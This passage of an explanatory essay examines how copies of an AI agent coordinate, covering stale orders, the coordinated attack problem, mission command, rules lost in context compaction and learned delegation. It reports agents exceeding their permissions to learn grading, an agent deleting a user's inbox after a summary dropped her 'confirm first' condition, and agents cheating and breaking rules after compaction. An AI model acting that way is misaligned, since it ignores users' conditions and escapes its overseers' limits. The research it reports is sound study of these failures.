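| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 86% |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 80% |

So one copy combined the halves easily, but two copies lost points doing it. In team theory, this loss is avoidable, because 50 rounds of plain text were enough for the copies to tell each other everything in most of these puzzles. The cut-off copy in the march example lost points because nobody could reach it, whereas these pairs lost points even though they could communicate.

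Weaker models lost about half of their solo score, and stronger ones lost less. On the timetable puzzles, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than one, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This doesn't contradict Marschak, because his comparison is with a single mind that makes the best possible use of what it knows. Actual models don't do that, and a second copy may catch something the first missed.

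Sun and colleagues found that failed pairs more often stated facts neither copy had seen, didn't ask each other questions, answered without first writing down the combined picture, and accepted an answer without checking it. In one game with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each copy had part of a street map. One copy listed the walls with rows and columns swapped, before its partner had told it anything about the layout. The partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned its route around walls that weren't there. This is a reason to worry about relying on copies to fill in gaps for themselves, especially as models given incomplete requests also tended to make up the missing detail. In a logic puzzle, two copies of the small model GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues for seven messages, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 answers right.

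Sun and colleagues recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, by adding four instructions to what the copies read at the start. Each copy had to give the source of every figure, either its own half or a particular message from its partner. It had to ask for one specific fact in its second message, and write out the facts from both halves together before proposing an answer. Neither copy could finish until the other had reworked the answer step by step, rather than just agreeing with it. The conversations became shorter, from about 18 messages to 16, although the messages themselves were longer.

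The most important instruction depended on the type of puzzle. In the spatial puzzles, all four instructions together recovered 27% of the loss, but only 2% without the one to rework the answer. In the relational puzzles, nearly all of the recovery depended on the instruction to give sources. In the timetable puzzles, dropping the compulsory question cut the recovery from 53% to 28%. The margins are wide, particularly for the relational puzzles, so a lead copy that doesn't know which kind of job it is handing out might as well include all four instructions.

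Sun and colleagues studied only pairs, and only puzzles whose answers a program can check. In a pair, a copy that lacks a fact knows its partner must have it, but in a team of ten it would first have to work out which of the nine others to ask.

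## What if orders arrive late or not at all?

The copies in Sun and colleagues' puzzles could write to each other at any time, and the puzzle stayed the same while they talked. A detached copy may have a bad connection and face a situation that keeps changing. Its orders can then be right when the lead copy sends them but wrong by the time the detached copy acts on them.

### Delay and change

How much a delay matters depends on how fast things change. Suppose events that would make an order wrong happen at random, once every *T* hours on average, and the order takes *d* hours to arrive. The chance that no such event happens on the way is e^(−*d*/*T*), where e is about 2.718. If the order takes *T* hours to arrive, that chance is about 37%.

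| Average time between changes | Delay | Chance that the order still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 hours, by courier | 0.37 |
| 4 hours | 1 second, by a working link | Almost 1 |
| 10 seconds | 1 second, by a working link | 0.90 |
| 10 seconds | 1 minute, because the link is down | 0.002 |

A fast link therefore solves the problem of late orders for copies whose work changes over hours or days, as most office work does. Jamming brings the problem back by making *d* longer. So does the need for secrecy, because a scouting drone has to stay silent if transmitting would give away its position.

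A faster opponent makes *T* shorter. A one-second link is 14,400 times as fast as a four-hour courier, but if the opponent also acts 14,400 times as fast, the situation changes about once a second, and an order still fits when it arrives only 37% of the time, as with the courier. This could easily happen in computer security or financial trading, where the opponent may also have copies of itself.

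The link also causes only part of the delay. The lead copy usually sends an order in response to a report, and it has to read the report and decide what to do. If it reasons for thirty seconds while the situation changes about every ten, its order has about a 5% chance of still fitting, even if the message arrives instantly. A lead copy with fifty helpers may take much longer to get to each report.

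The formula probably gives too optimistic a result for a copy facing an enemy, because it assumes that changes come at random. A sensible enemy would jam the link just before moving.

### Old news in the context

A copy can be out of date even with a perfect link, because what it has read stays unchanged in its context while *T* keeps running. *CoAgent* (2026) calls this the stale-view gap, where an agent keeps using a value it has read after somebody else has changed it.

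*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) measured the effect with 40 questions that agents had to answer from a folder of documents. The researchers altered a fact in the documents, then restored the original as soon as the agent had read the altered version. The correct answer was the one based on the restored documents. Without tampering, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. With tampering, they got these numbers right:

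| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool showing the exact change, compulsory before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Corrected text in place of the old, or an order to reread | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The agents took hardly any more steps with the alert than without it, which suggests that they seldom reread the file. The last row shows Liu and colleagues' own system, Concord, which tracks the source of each passage in the context. It can correct only the changes it detects, and in this test it was monitoring the files. Every question involved a stale fact by design, so the table doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary work.

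Correcting an agent's facts isn't always enough, because the agent may already have made a plan from the old ones. In the main test in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), a relevant update always arrived after an agent had planned but before it acted. Agents that only updated their memory acted on obsolete plans 330 times. Announcing every change to every agent and having each agent check with whoever held the information just before acting both worked well. Announcing was quicker when the facts changed rarely, and checking was quicker when they changed often.

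Lead copies tend to be reassured when their helpers agree. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) points out that agents may agree only because their information is equally old. It recommends recording when each fact was observed, which adds a few words to each report. Napoleon and Grouchy agreed on the 17th that the Prussians were probably out of the fight, and it would have helped them both to ask how old that idea was.

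### Two generals and a messenger

Some messages never arrive, and the sender may not find out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment of 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. In 21% of the failures, nothing looked wrong at first. Chains of agents and teams with a hierarchy completed only about 3% of their tasks, while flat teams, where information had more than one route, completed 53%. A lead copy with detached helpers is a hierarchy, so the lead ought to give the helpers a way to reach one another.

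A sender can ask for confirmation that an order arrived, and the confirmation can be confirmed too, but no number of confirmations is enough in the coordinated attack problem, a puzzle the computer scientist Jim Gray set out in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes General A and General B camped on two hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They have made no plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured, though on this night every messenger gets through.

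1. A sends word to attack at dawn, and B receives it. A doesn't know that B has received it, so A won't attack yet.
2. B sends a confirmation, and A receives it. B doesn't know that A has received it, and he knows that A won't attack without it. So B won't attack.
3. A confirms the confirmation, and B receives it. Now A doesn't know whether his latest message arrived, and he knows that B is waiting for it.

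This goes on forever, because no number of delivered messages is enough. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two must attack together or not at all, the other general has to attack even if that message never reaches him. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a smaller number would have worked, which is a contradiction. That leaves only zero, and with no messages B has never heard of the attack.

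The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each message that arrives adds one more level, so no finite number of messages is enough. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may fail to arrive, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them.

This proof also applies to copies, because it already assumes that the generals have nearly everything Patel and Dai promise. The generals want the same thing and reason perfectly. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* treats them as one team with identical payoffs, playing against an environment that determines which messages arrive.

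### Agreeing a rule beforehand

The generals would have no problem if they had agreed to attack at dawn before they separated. Halpern and Moses note that a group can have common knowledge of things built into its members before they joined. For copies, that could include anything in the weights and in any instructions they all receive and know they all receive. A lead copy can put the same page of rules into a thousand contexts in seconds, and each copy can work out what the others will do under those rules.

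The lead copy has to write the rules down. Copies that had to invent a signal for a cat or a dog often chose different ones. Li and colleagues found that when copies of Claude Sonnet 5 or Qwen-3.8-Flash failed to communicate in the bomb game, it was mostly because they never established a shared code.

A rule agreed in advance can't include news that only one copy will get later. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, therefore change the story so that General A learns during the night whether the enemy is ready. In this version an attack makes sense only if the enemy is unready, and B can't know that without a message. They also drop the demand for certainty and ask which rule does best on average.

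Suppose the enemy is unready 80% of the time and one messenger in a hundred goes missing. A victory is worth 1, staying in camp is worth 0, and any failed attack is worth −10.

| Rule | Average result |
|---|---|
| A attacks if the enemy is unready; B always attacks | −1.20 |
| A attacks if the enemy is unready; B attacks if A's message arrives | 0.71 |
| A attacks only if B's confirmation arrives; B attacks if A's message arrives | 0.70 |

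Asking for the confirmation makes things slightly worse. Instead of A attacking alone when his message goes missing, B attacks alone when the confirmation goes missing, and the two attack together less often. Under the best rule, they attack together on 99% of the nights when the enemy is unready, which is close enough to certainty for most commanders. If more than one messenger in eleven went missing, they would do better to stay in camp, unless they could send several by different routes.

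Shared aims help when messages can be lost. Morris and Shin show that if each general cares only about his own division, and they keep confirming each other's confirmations, they may never attack. When General A hears nothing back, he thinks it slightly more likely that his own message was lost than that B's reply was, so he holds back. B foresees this and becomes cautious too, and the same doubt arises with every later message. If the generals can trust each other to follow the agreed rule, they attack after a single message.

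All this assumes that messengers go missing by chance, but a jammer can choose which message to stop. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) analyse a defence devised by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch. One general secretly picks a random number between 1 and the number of message rounds they have time for, and sends it along with his messages. The generals attack only if their exchange of confirmations reaches that number. Their counts can differ by at most one, so a jammer who can't read the messages can make one general attack without the other only if he happens to cut the link at the secret number. With ten rounds, he has one chance in ten. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no rule can do better in the worst case, so halving the risk means doubling the number of rounds.

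Copies can also often manage without acting at exactly the same time. If messages always arrive but take up to a second, no rule can make two copies start at the same instant, but it is easy to have them start within a second of each other.

### Three copies claim one task

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that had a rule for dividing the work with teams that had to divide it as they went. Each team of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 had to write twenty small functions for a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a drawing program. In some jobs nearly all the functions were independent, and in others sixteen formed a chain in which each needed the one before.

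The copies worked in rounds. At the start of each round they all received the same list of who was doing what, then acted at the same time. In one experiment a program had assigned the functions beforehand, while in the other the copies claimed functions themselves and could discuss who took which.

In the second experiment, the list was out of date as soon as any copy acted on it. In the first round of one run, three copies of Gemini claimed the same function and wrote it differently. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. Copies in other runs edited a file at the same moment as a team-mate, replaced a file a team-mate had already written, or started a function before the one it depended on existed.

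| Median result | Work shared out beforehand | Copies claim their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one copy | 1.36 times as fast | 0.88 times as fast |
| Failed tests during the run | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest copy, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that claimed their own work sent more messages, and larger teams sent more than smaller ones. Many of the messages were useless. In one Gemini run that Mieczkowski and colleagues quote as an illustration, and which may well be extreme, 45% of the replies contributed nothing. An idle copy kept reporting that it was idle, praised its partner for finishing tasks, and at the end offered to stand by and cheer. In another run, a copy of Claude sent the same message for thirteen rounds to say that it was blocked on a task. The message gave the task's owner as Dev3, the sender's own name, so the copy may have been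 waiting for itself.

Dividing the work in advance was clearly better here, but it was easy because the researchers had specified all twenty functions beforehand and nothing changed during the run. Its one weakness was the wait for slow copies, because no other copy could take over their work. With a real opponent, or a project whose tasks only become clear along the way, a fixed division of work would become outdated like any other order.

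### Detailed orders and orders with a purpose

In mission command, the commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and why, gives him the means, and lets him choose the method instead of giving him detailed orders. The Prussian army developed this approach in the nineteenth century as *Auftragstaktik*. The historian Martin van Creveld traced the problem of command from ancient Greece to Vietnam in *Command in War* (1987). An article in War on the Rocks credits him with distinguishing command by direction, by planning and by influence.

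| Style | What the commander does | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Gives orders as events unfold | A fast link that stays up |
| Planning | Settles everything beforehand | Few surprises |
| Influence | Gives the purpose and lets subordinates choose | Subordinates with good judgement |

Frederick the Great controlled planning and execution himself and trained his army to work that way. Napoleon at his best planned centrally but relied on his subordinates' initiative, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Failed Thermostat* (2018). This worked with Davout. The Prussians later made the approach less dependent on having a commander like Davout by training their staff officers in one common theory and letting whoever was on the spot decide. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff* calls this the only workable solution to the problem that overwhelmed Napoleon, even after the arrival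 of the telephone and radio. Historians disagree about how consistently the German army practised it.

In the staleness formula, a faster link reduces *d*, the delay, while mission command increases *T*, the average time before an order stops fitting the situation. An order to "march on Wavre" fails as soon as the enemy leaves Wavre, but an order to "keep the Prussians away from Wellington" still applies wherever they go. Suppose the situation changes enough to spoil a detailed order every four hours on average, but the purpose changes only every two days. After a six-hour delay, the detailed order has a 22% chance of still fitting and the purpose has an 88% chance. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian General Staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870, thought that acts of war were "spontaneous actions in response to the military situation of the moment", in a passage quoted by NDU Press, the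 US National Defense University's publisher.

Detailed orders are still better when many parts have to fit together exactly. The German army was famous for mission command, but General Guderian's tank corps rehearsed extensively before crossing the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940, and his chief of staff issued a detailed order to synchronise the crossing (another NDU Press article, 2020). The Germans had learned the risks of looser control in 1914, when their commanders in France had wide freedom and poor communications with headquarters, and a gap opened between two of their armies during the Battle of the Marne. A commander may also hesitate too long to interfere. At Gallipoli in 1915, Sir Ian Hamilton felt unable to step in when his subordinate's first landings went wrong (*Understanding Command Approaches*).

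The usual objection to mission command is that the commander must be able to trust subordinates to choose well. Grouchy had never held an independent command, and Napoleon could reasonably have doubted his judgment. A copy of the lead has the lead's skill and training, so the lead risks less by letting it choose the method. Copies also start with the kind of common thinking that the Prussians took years to give their officers. If the lead writes out every step, it also makes the copy's decisions for it, using older information than the copy will have.

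But a copy with the commander's judgement still needs to know the commander's purpose. For a copy in Grouchy's place, a good order might have read: "Stop the Prussians from joining Wellington. If they turn west, get between them and me, even if that means losing a battle. If you have heard nothing from me by noon, assume that I am fighting Wellington at Waterloo." With the last sentence, the copy knows what to assume if it hears nothing, which could otherwise mean that the lead has nothing to say, is slow, or has lost its connection.

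Such an order also needs limits. OpenAI's agents went well beyond their permission in July 2026 while trying to learn how the company would grade their work, and an agent that is free to choose its method can choose a harmful one. A lead copy can state the purpose and say which actions need approval. When the link is down, those actions have to wait, and the delay is justified if the action can't be undone.

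## How much of the plan can a copy hold and pass on?

A newly started copy has the skills stored in its weights, but its only information about the current plan is what its context contains. A lead copy can state the purpose of the work and rule out certain actions, but this helps only if the message reaches the copy doing the work and stays in its context until it acts.

A lead agent tends to assume, wrongly, that the helpers it starts know what it knows, according to *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026). Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, whose coding agent Devin can now manage other Devins.

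### What to give a new copy

The lead copy can hand over its whole context, a summary of it, or a brief written for the job. Suppose its context has grown to 300,000 tokens and it wants ten helpers. The sizes of the summary and the brief are invented.

| What each helper gets | Reading for ten helpers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The whole context, 300,000 tokens | 3,000,000 tokens | The helper overlooks what matters, or picks up the lead copy's bad habits |
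| A summary, 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | The summary leaves out a condition |
| A written brief, 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | The lead copy doesn't foresee what the helper will need |

If the lead copy passes on its full history, it doesn't have to guess which parts matter. Yan found this a reasonable default when a weaker model queries a stronger one for advice, because the stronger model might otherwise lack a fact it needs. But even a full history leaves out whatever happens after the copies separate.

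Writing a brief is harder than reading one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends helpers to search the web. Early on, the lead agent wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each helper an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

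In the system from *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a brief gives a helper a limited goal, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still to satisfy. The helper reports its findings, its sources and what it is still unsure of, and another copy checks the report before it enters the lead copy's context.

### Bigger windows

Context windows have grown quickly. Anthropic's research system of June 2025 cut off any context longer than 200,000 tokens, so its lead agent began by saving its plan outside the context. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had windows of about a million tokens, enough to hold roughly ten novels.

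Models use a full context window less well than a nearly empty one. They tend to miss information in the middle of a long text. In a 2025 report on what it called context rot, the software company Chroma found that performance falls as the input grows, even when the input contains the relevant facts. Yan's explanation is that a model has too few attention heads, the parts that pick out which earlier words matter for the next one, to cover all the text that builds up over hours of work.

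Long contexts are also harder to summarise. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted conditions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in long sessions and checked whether summaries kept them. In one set, summaries of 10,000-token sessions kept about 90% of the conditions. At 100,000 tokens, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two summarising instructions.

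### How summaries lose the rules

When a context nears its limit, usually at 90 to 95% of the window, the software running the agent prompts the model to summarise its work so far, then discards the old context and starts a new one from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. It is in effect a handover from one copy to another, and the instruction in *RECAP* (2026) is to write "a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task". An agent that works alone for days is therefore a chain of copies, and it can lose part of its orders without delegating anything.

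*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured these losses. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program that they could run but whose code they couldn't see. Three rules against cheating forbade them to copy the original, use the internet, or pass off a wrapper around the original as their own work. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, nothing in the new context can restore it.

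On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. The later averages may therefore partly reflect which models' runs lasted long enough to be counted. Losing the rules didn't start the cheating, because the agents that cheated began before their first summary.

Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. The next summary kept 81% of the programmers' instructions. It lost 6% of those about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. They suspect that a model includes in a summary what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. An agent can also recover much of what it was building from its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the context.

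This explains why task scores can hide the damage. Salle and colleagues forced models to summarise at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which had a 400,000-token window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one of the three tests when it had to summarise early. Salle and colleagues contrast their tests with others' work on a GPT-5 agent that summarised as it went. That agent scored 70.5 on a web-search test but 0.1 on one where the answer depended on almost every line of the input.

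In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. Wang and colleagues modelled an experiment on this accident. A user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction replaced the conversation with a summary. Afterwards, when the user typed something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. Only 25 of the summaries kept the user's condition. By the researchers' counts, the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 whose summaries had lost the condition.

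In Wang and colleagues' controlled tests, the summaries kept only 17% of the conditions, far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found. Wang's team used mostly small open models and built many of the long sessions by joining separate conversations on similar topics, where a single old condition is easy to overlook. A lead copy running on a strong model should keep closer to 81%, though it would still lose about one instruction in five.

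Rules learned in training survive summarising much better than rules given during a session. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, let the session run on, summarised it and then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule that was still in view, but after one summary they broke it 30% of the time. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as sending email only in English, but by 6 for prohibitions that models learn in training, such as not revealing someone's social security number. A commander can't train each day's orders into the weights, so they are the kind of rule that summaries lose.

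Chen also had one model act on another's summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it acted on its own summaries, but 53% when it acted on DeepSeek's. Copies that all summarise badly will therefore keep passing one another bad summaries, however well they follow the rules they can see. Chen kept the summaries very short, which made them more likely to lose the rule. When he cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

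### A condition passed down the line

Suppose a condition such as "only after the rearguard has crossed" has a 0.95 probability of surviving each handover. If the losses are independent, its probability of surviving *n* handovers is 0.95ⁿ.

| Chance that one handover keeps the condition | After 3 handovers | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
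| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If each copy commands ten others, three levels of orders reach a thousand copies, so a chain of command rarely needs ten handovers. But the lead copy may summarise its own context several times before writing an order, and each copy below it may do the same before acting.

The losses that Salle and colleagues measured follow the formula only roughly. The first summary kept 69% of the rules on average. If every summary had done the same, about 3% would have remained after ten, but 36% did. From the second summary to the tenth, each kept about 93% of the rules in the one before it. The first handover seems to be the riskiest, perhaps because a rule that survives it is then in a short text where the model can easily find it.

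Napoleon's order at the Elster bridge went through three handovers. If each had a 95% chance of preserving the condition that the rearguard cross first, that condition would have failed to reach the corporal about one time in seven. The corporal was instead told to light the fuse when the enemy appeared. This instruction was short and easy to act on, and in an orderly retreat it would have meant the same thing, because the enemy would have appeared only after the last French soldiers had crossed. A model summarising the order for whoever had to light the fuse could easily have made the same change.

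### Keeping the condition attached

The remedy that uses the fewest tokens is to pass the original order down unchanged alongside whatever each level adds. A forty-word order is about 50 tokens, so sending it to a thousand copies takes about 50,000. If the corporal had known the original order, he would have had a reason to wait, because he could see French soldiers on the bridge.

*RECAP* keeps the original task word for word beside each summary, together with the agent's most recent step. Chen put the rule back after every summary, which took about 47 tokens, and the models stopped breaking it. In Wang and colleagues' system, a small model reads each message from the user and adds any condition to a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the conditions. It raised the share of two-option questions in which the models chose the permitted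 answer from about 54%, little better than guessing, to at least 93%.

Repeating an order doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the condition after the summary. The original order also can't include a condition that someone discovers halfway through the job. A permanent list of conditions may include some that the user has since withdrawn, so someone has to keep it up to date.

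Stating the reason for an order gives a copy another way to work out the condition. At the Elster, the reason was to stop the enemy from following once the army was across, and the corporal could have inferred the condition from that. If the condition and the reason each survive a handover with probability 0.95, and independently, the chance of losing both over three handovers is about 2%, compared with 14% for losing the condition alone. The real gain is probably smaller, because a summary short enough to omit one may well omit both.

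The decision to take an irreversible action should stay with someone who can see whether the condition for it is met, who may not be the most senior copy. Napoleon couldn't see the rearguard. The corporal didn't know which corps would cross last, so if the bridge had been empty for a minute, he could not have told whether more men were coming. By the usual account, Montfort had left to find this out, so he should have kept the decision and had the corporal light the fuse only on his order.

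Sometimes nobody can check the situation in time, so the copy on the spot needs to know how bad each mistake would be. If blowing up the bridge too early is four times as bad as blowing it up too late, the corporal should light the fuse only when he is more than 80% sure that the rearguard is across. When a copy is about to delete a database, waiting often does little harm, so the threshold should be much higher.

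Developers can also put the condition into the tool instead of the order. The software that deletes files could require a person's approval or a backup before it runs, whatever the copy's context contains by then. People seem to want such limits. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), twenty students gave everyday tasks to a general-purpose agent and were bothered less by its mistakes than by its doing things they would not have authorised.

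### Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025 the two companies published seemingly opposite advice on consecutive days. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagined an agent that splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two helpers. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves incorrectly. Giving both helpers the full history might prevent this misunderstanding, but they could still choose visual styles that clash, because neither can see the other's decisions. Yan advised using a single agent with one continuous context. For very long jobs he suggested adding a model that compresses the history, which he warned was "hard to get right".

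Anthropic reported that, on its internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 helpers beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%, though the helpers were not copies of the lead. Such teams used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic thought separate contexts were a large part of the benefit, because each helper could read a great deal and return only the important parts.

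Anthropic and Yan disagreed less than the title of Yan's essay suggests. Anthropic wrote that teams of agents are poorly suited to jobs where they all need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and that most programming has less work that can be done in parallel than research does. Two helpers can search for different facts independently, but when they write parts of one program, each one's choices restrict the other's.

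In September 2025 Yan was still comparing divided work to a game of telephone, according to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). By April 2026 Cognition was using teams in which several agents can research, advise or review, but only one writes. Cognition also lets a manager Devin divide a large job among child Devins, which took more work than Yan expected. The managers gave overly detailed orders when they knew little about the code, and the children didn't tell one another about relevant discoveries. Yan still thinks loose swarms of agents are mostly a distraction.

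Anthropic has since had agents build a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Yan replies that such projects have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Anthropic's own 2026 experiments gave his caution some support, since most of its models did badly when the group's decision depended on facts that were each known to only one member.

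Many models now delegate without much prompting. On the accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started helpers in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about one run in eight. The study attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better results.

### Training a model to delegate to itself

Both companies shaped delegation mainly through instructions. In *General learned delegation by clones*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained it into the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They gave the model one tool, which starts copies of the model in separate contexts and returns their answers. The lead copy chooses how many to start and what to tell each one.

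They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. The whole team earned a reward of 1 if the lead copy's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus penalties if the lead copy or the longest-running helper wrote too much. Because all the copies had the same weights, this training taught the model both roles.

Li, Chen and colleagues used a crude rule to decide which copies had earned a share of the joint reward. The model did not learn from any copy that failed to return a readable answer. Without this rule, five of eight training runs ended no better than they had started, and the other three were very unstable.

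They tested the method on long sums with up to ten operations, two sets of hard mathematics problems, and questions that require facts from several documents. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Test | Original model | Trained to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Long sums | 0.68 (2,028) | 0.83 (1,705) |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 0.47 (3,928) | 0.47 (1,850) |
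| MATH-Hard | 0.50 (1,124) | 0.57 (932) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, several documents | 0.65 (1,214) | 0.70 (644) |
| MuSiQue, several documents | 0.35 (2,417) | 0.51 (810) |

The trained model was at least as accurate everywhere and used fewer tokens. But a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length in a single context did better on both sets of mathematics problems, scoring 0.81 on AIME and 0.66 on MATH-Hard, though it used far more tokens. In the document tests the researchers forced the model to use helpers, so those gains are weak evidence of whether it had learned when to delegate.

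One trained lead copy sent eight helpers to work out the three main parts of a sum, but the last helper added the parts up wrongly and the team lost its reward. In an earlier stage of training, a lead copy started five helpers on overlapping parts of one calculation. Two ran out of room, so the lead took a finished result from another helper and started a new one to finish the calculation.

These tasks are also unusually easy to brief, because an instruction like "Multiply these two numbers" contains everything a helper needs. The result shows that a model can learn to divide work, but not that it can learn which facts a detached copy will need. *Hermes* (2026) describes that larger skill as deciding what to hand over, deciding what to keep in a summary, and reasoning from the summary afterwards, but it trains only the first.

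### Can copies merge again?

Patel's imagined company depends on a central AI that reabsorbs what its copies have learned on the job. That knowledge is in their contexts and in any files they have written.

Text is the easiest thing for a lead copy to reabsorb from its helpers. If a hundred helpers each fill a context of 200,000 tokens, together they hold 20 million, twenty times what fits in a million-token window. If each writes a 2,000-token report, the lead copy can read them all and still have 800,000 tokens free, but it will have read a hundredth as many tokens as the helpers did. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI versions of particular people, accepts this limit. It proposes a delegate that starts with only the part of the original's state that its task requires, works for a limited time, and ends with a final report instead of rejoining the original.

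Files avoid part of this loss, since the lead copy can open them when it needs a detail. But they leave out anything a helper noticed and thought too minor to record. Two helpers' files may also contradict each other, and then someone has to decide which is right.

A developer could instead train the model further on the copies' records. Ordinary further training tends to make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reduces this by showing the model a demonstration and using its responses to teach the same model without the demonstration. The method learned new tasks better than ordinary training did, and one model learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. This may suit lessons worth keeping permanently. It would be impractical for temporary facts, such as a bridge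 being down this afternoon, and copies already running would keep their old weights until someone restarted them.

Patel also hopes that copies will exchange internal numbers. As a model reads, it stores some numbers for each token, called the key-value cache, and uses them to choose the next word. Two copies with the same weights store these numbers in the same form, so one can load the other's cache and continue from where the other stopped. Software already reuses caches when several copies begin with the same long text. This saves the new copy reading time but not space, because the cache takes up as much of the window as the text would. Salle and colleagues mention methods that shrink a cache by keeping the entries for only some tokens, but this can also lose a condition of the plan.

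Joining two caches is harder than copying one. Each entry depends on everything the copy had read before that point, so one helper's entries can't simply be added after another's. A lead copy can therefore split into ten exact copies in moments, but it can't then combine their ten caches into one copy that remembers all ten jobs. People can't read a cache as they can read a report, so a company that let its copies communicate through caches would find it harder to check what they told one another.

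## What if every copy makes the same mistake?

A copy of Napoleon in Grouchy's place would have set out with Napoleon's belief that the Prussians were out of the fight, and would probably have weighed later reports much as he did.

A correlated error is a mistake that several agents make together because they reason alike, so they can't catch it in one another. Copies can share a mistake through their contexts or their weights. If the lead copy passes on a false belief, a fresh copy that never reads it avoids the mistake. But if training produced a habit of underrating a beaten enemy, every copy with those weights has it, including the fresh one.

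### What ten opinions are worth

The damage depends on the correlation *r* between the agents' errors. It is 0 if one agent's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more or less likely, and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. A group of *n* agents is worth about as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

The formula follows from the variance of the group's results. If each agent is right with probability *p* and they err independently, the share that is right has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that correlated errors multiply this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent agents that would have the same variance.

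| Correlation between errors | 3 agents count as | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
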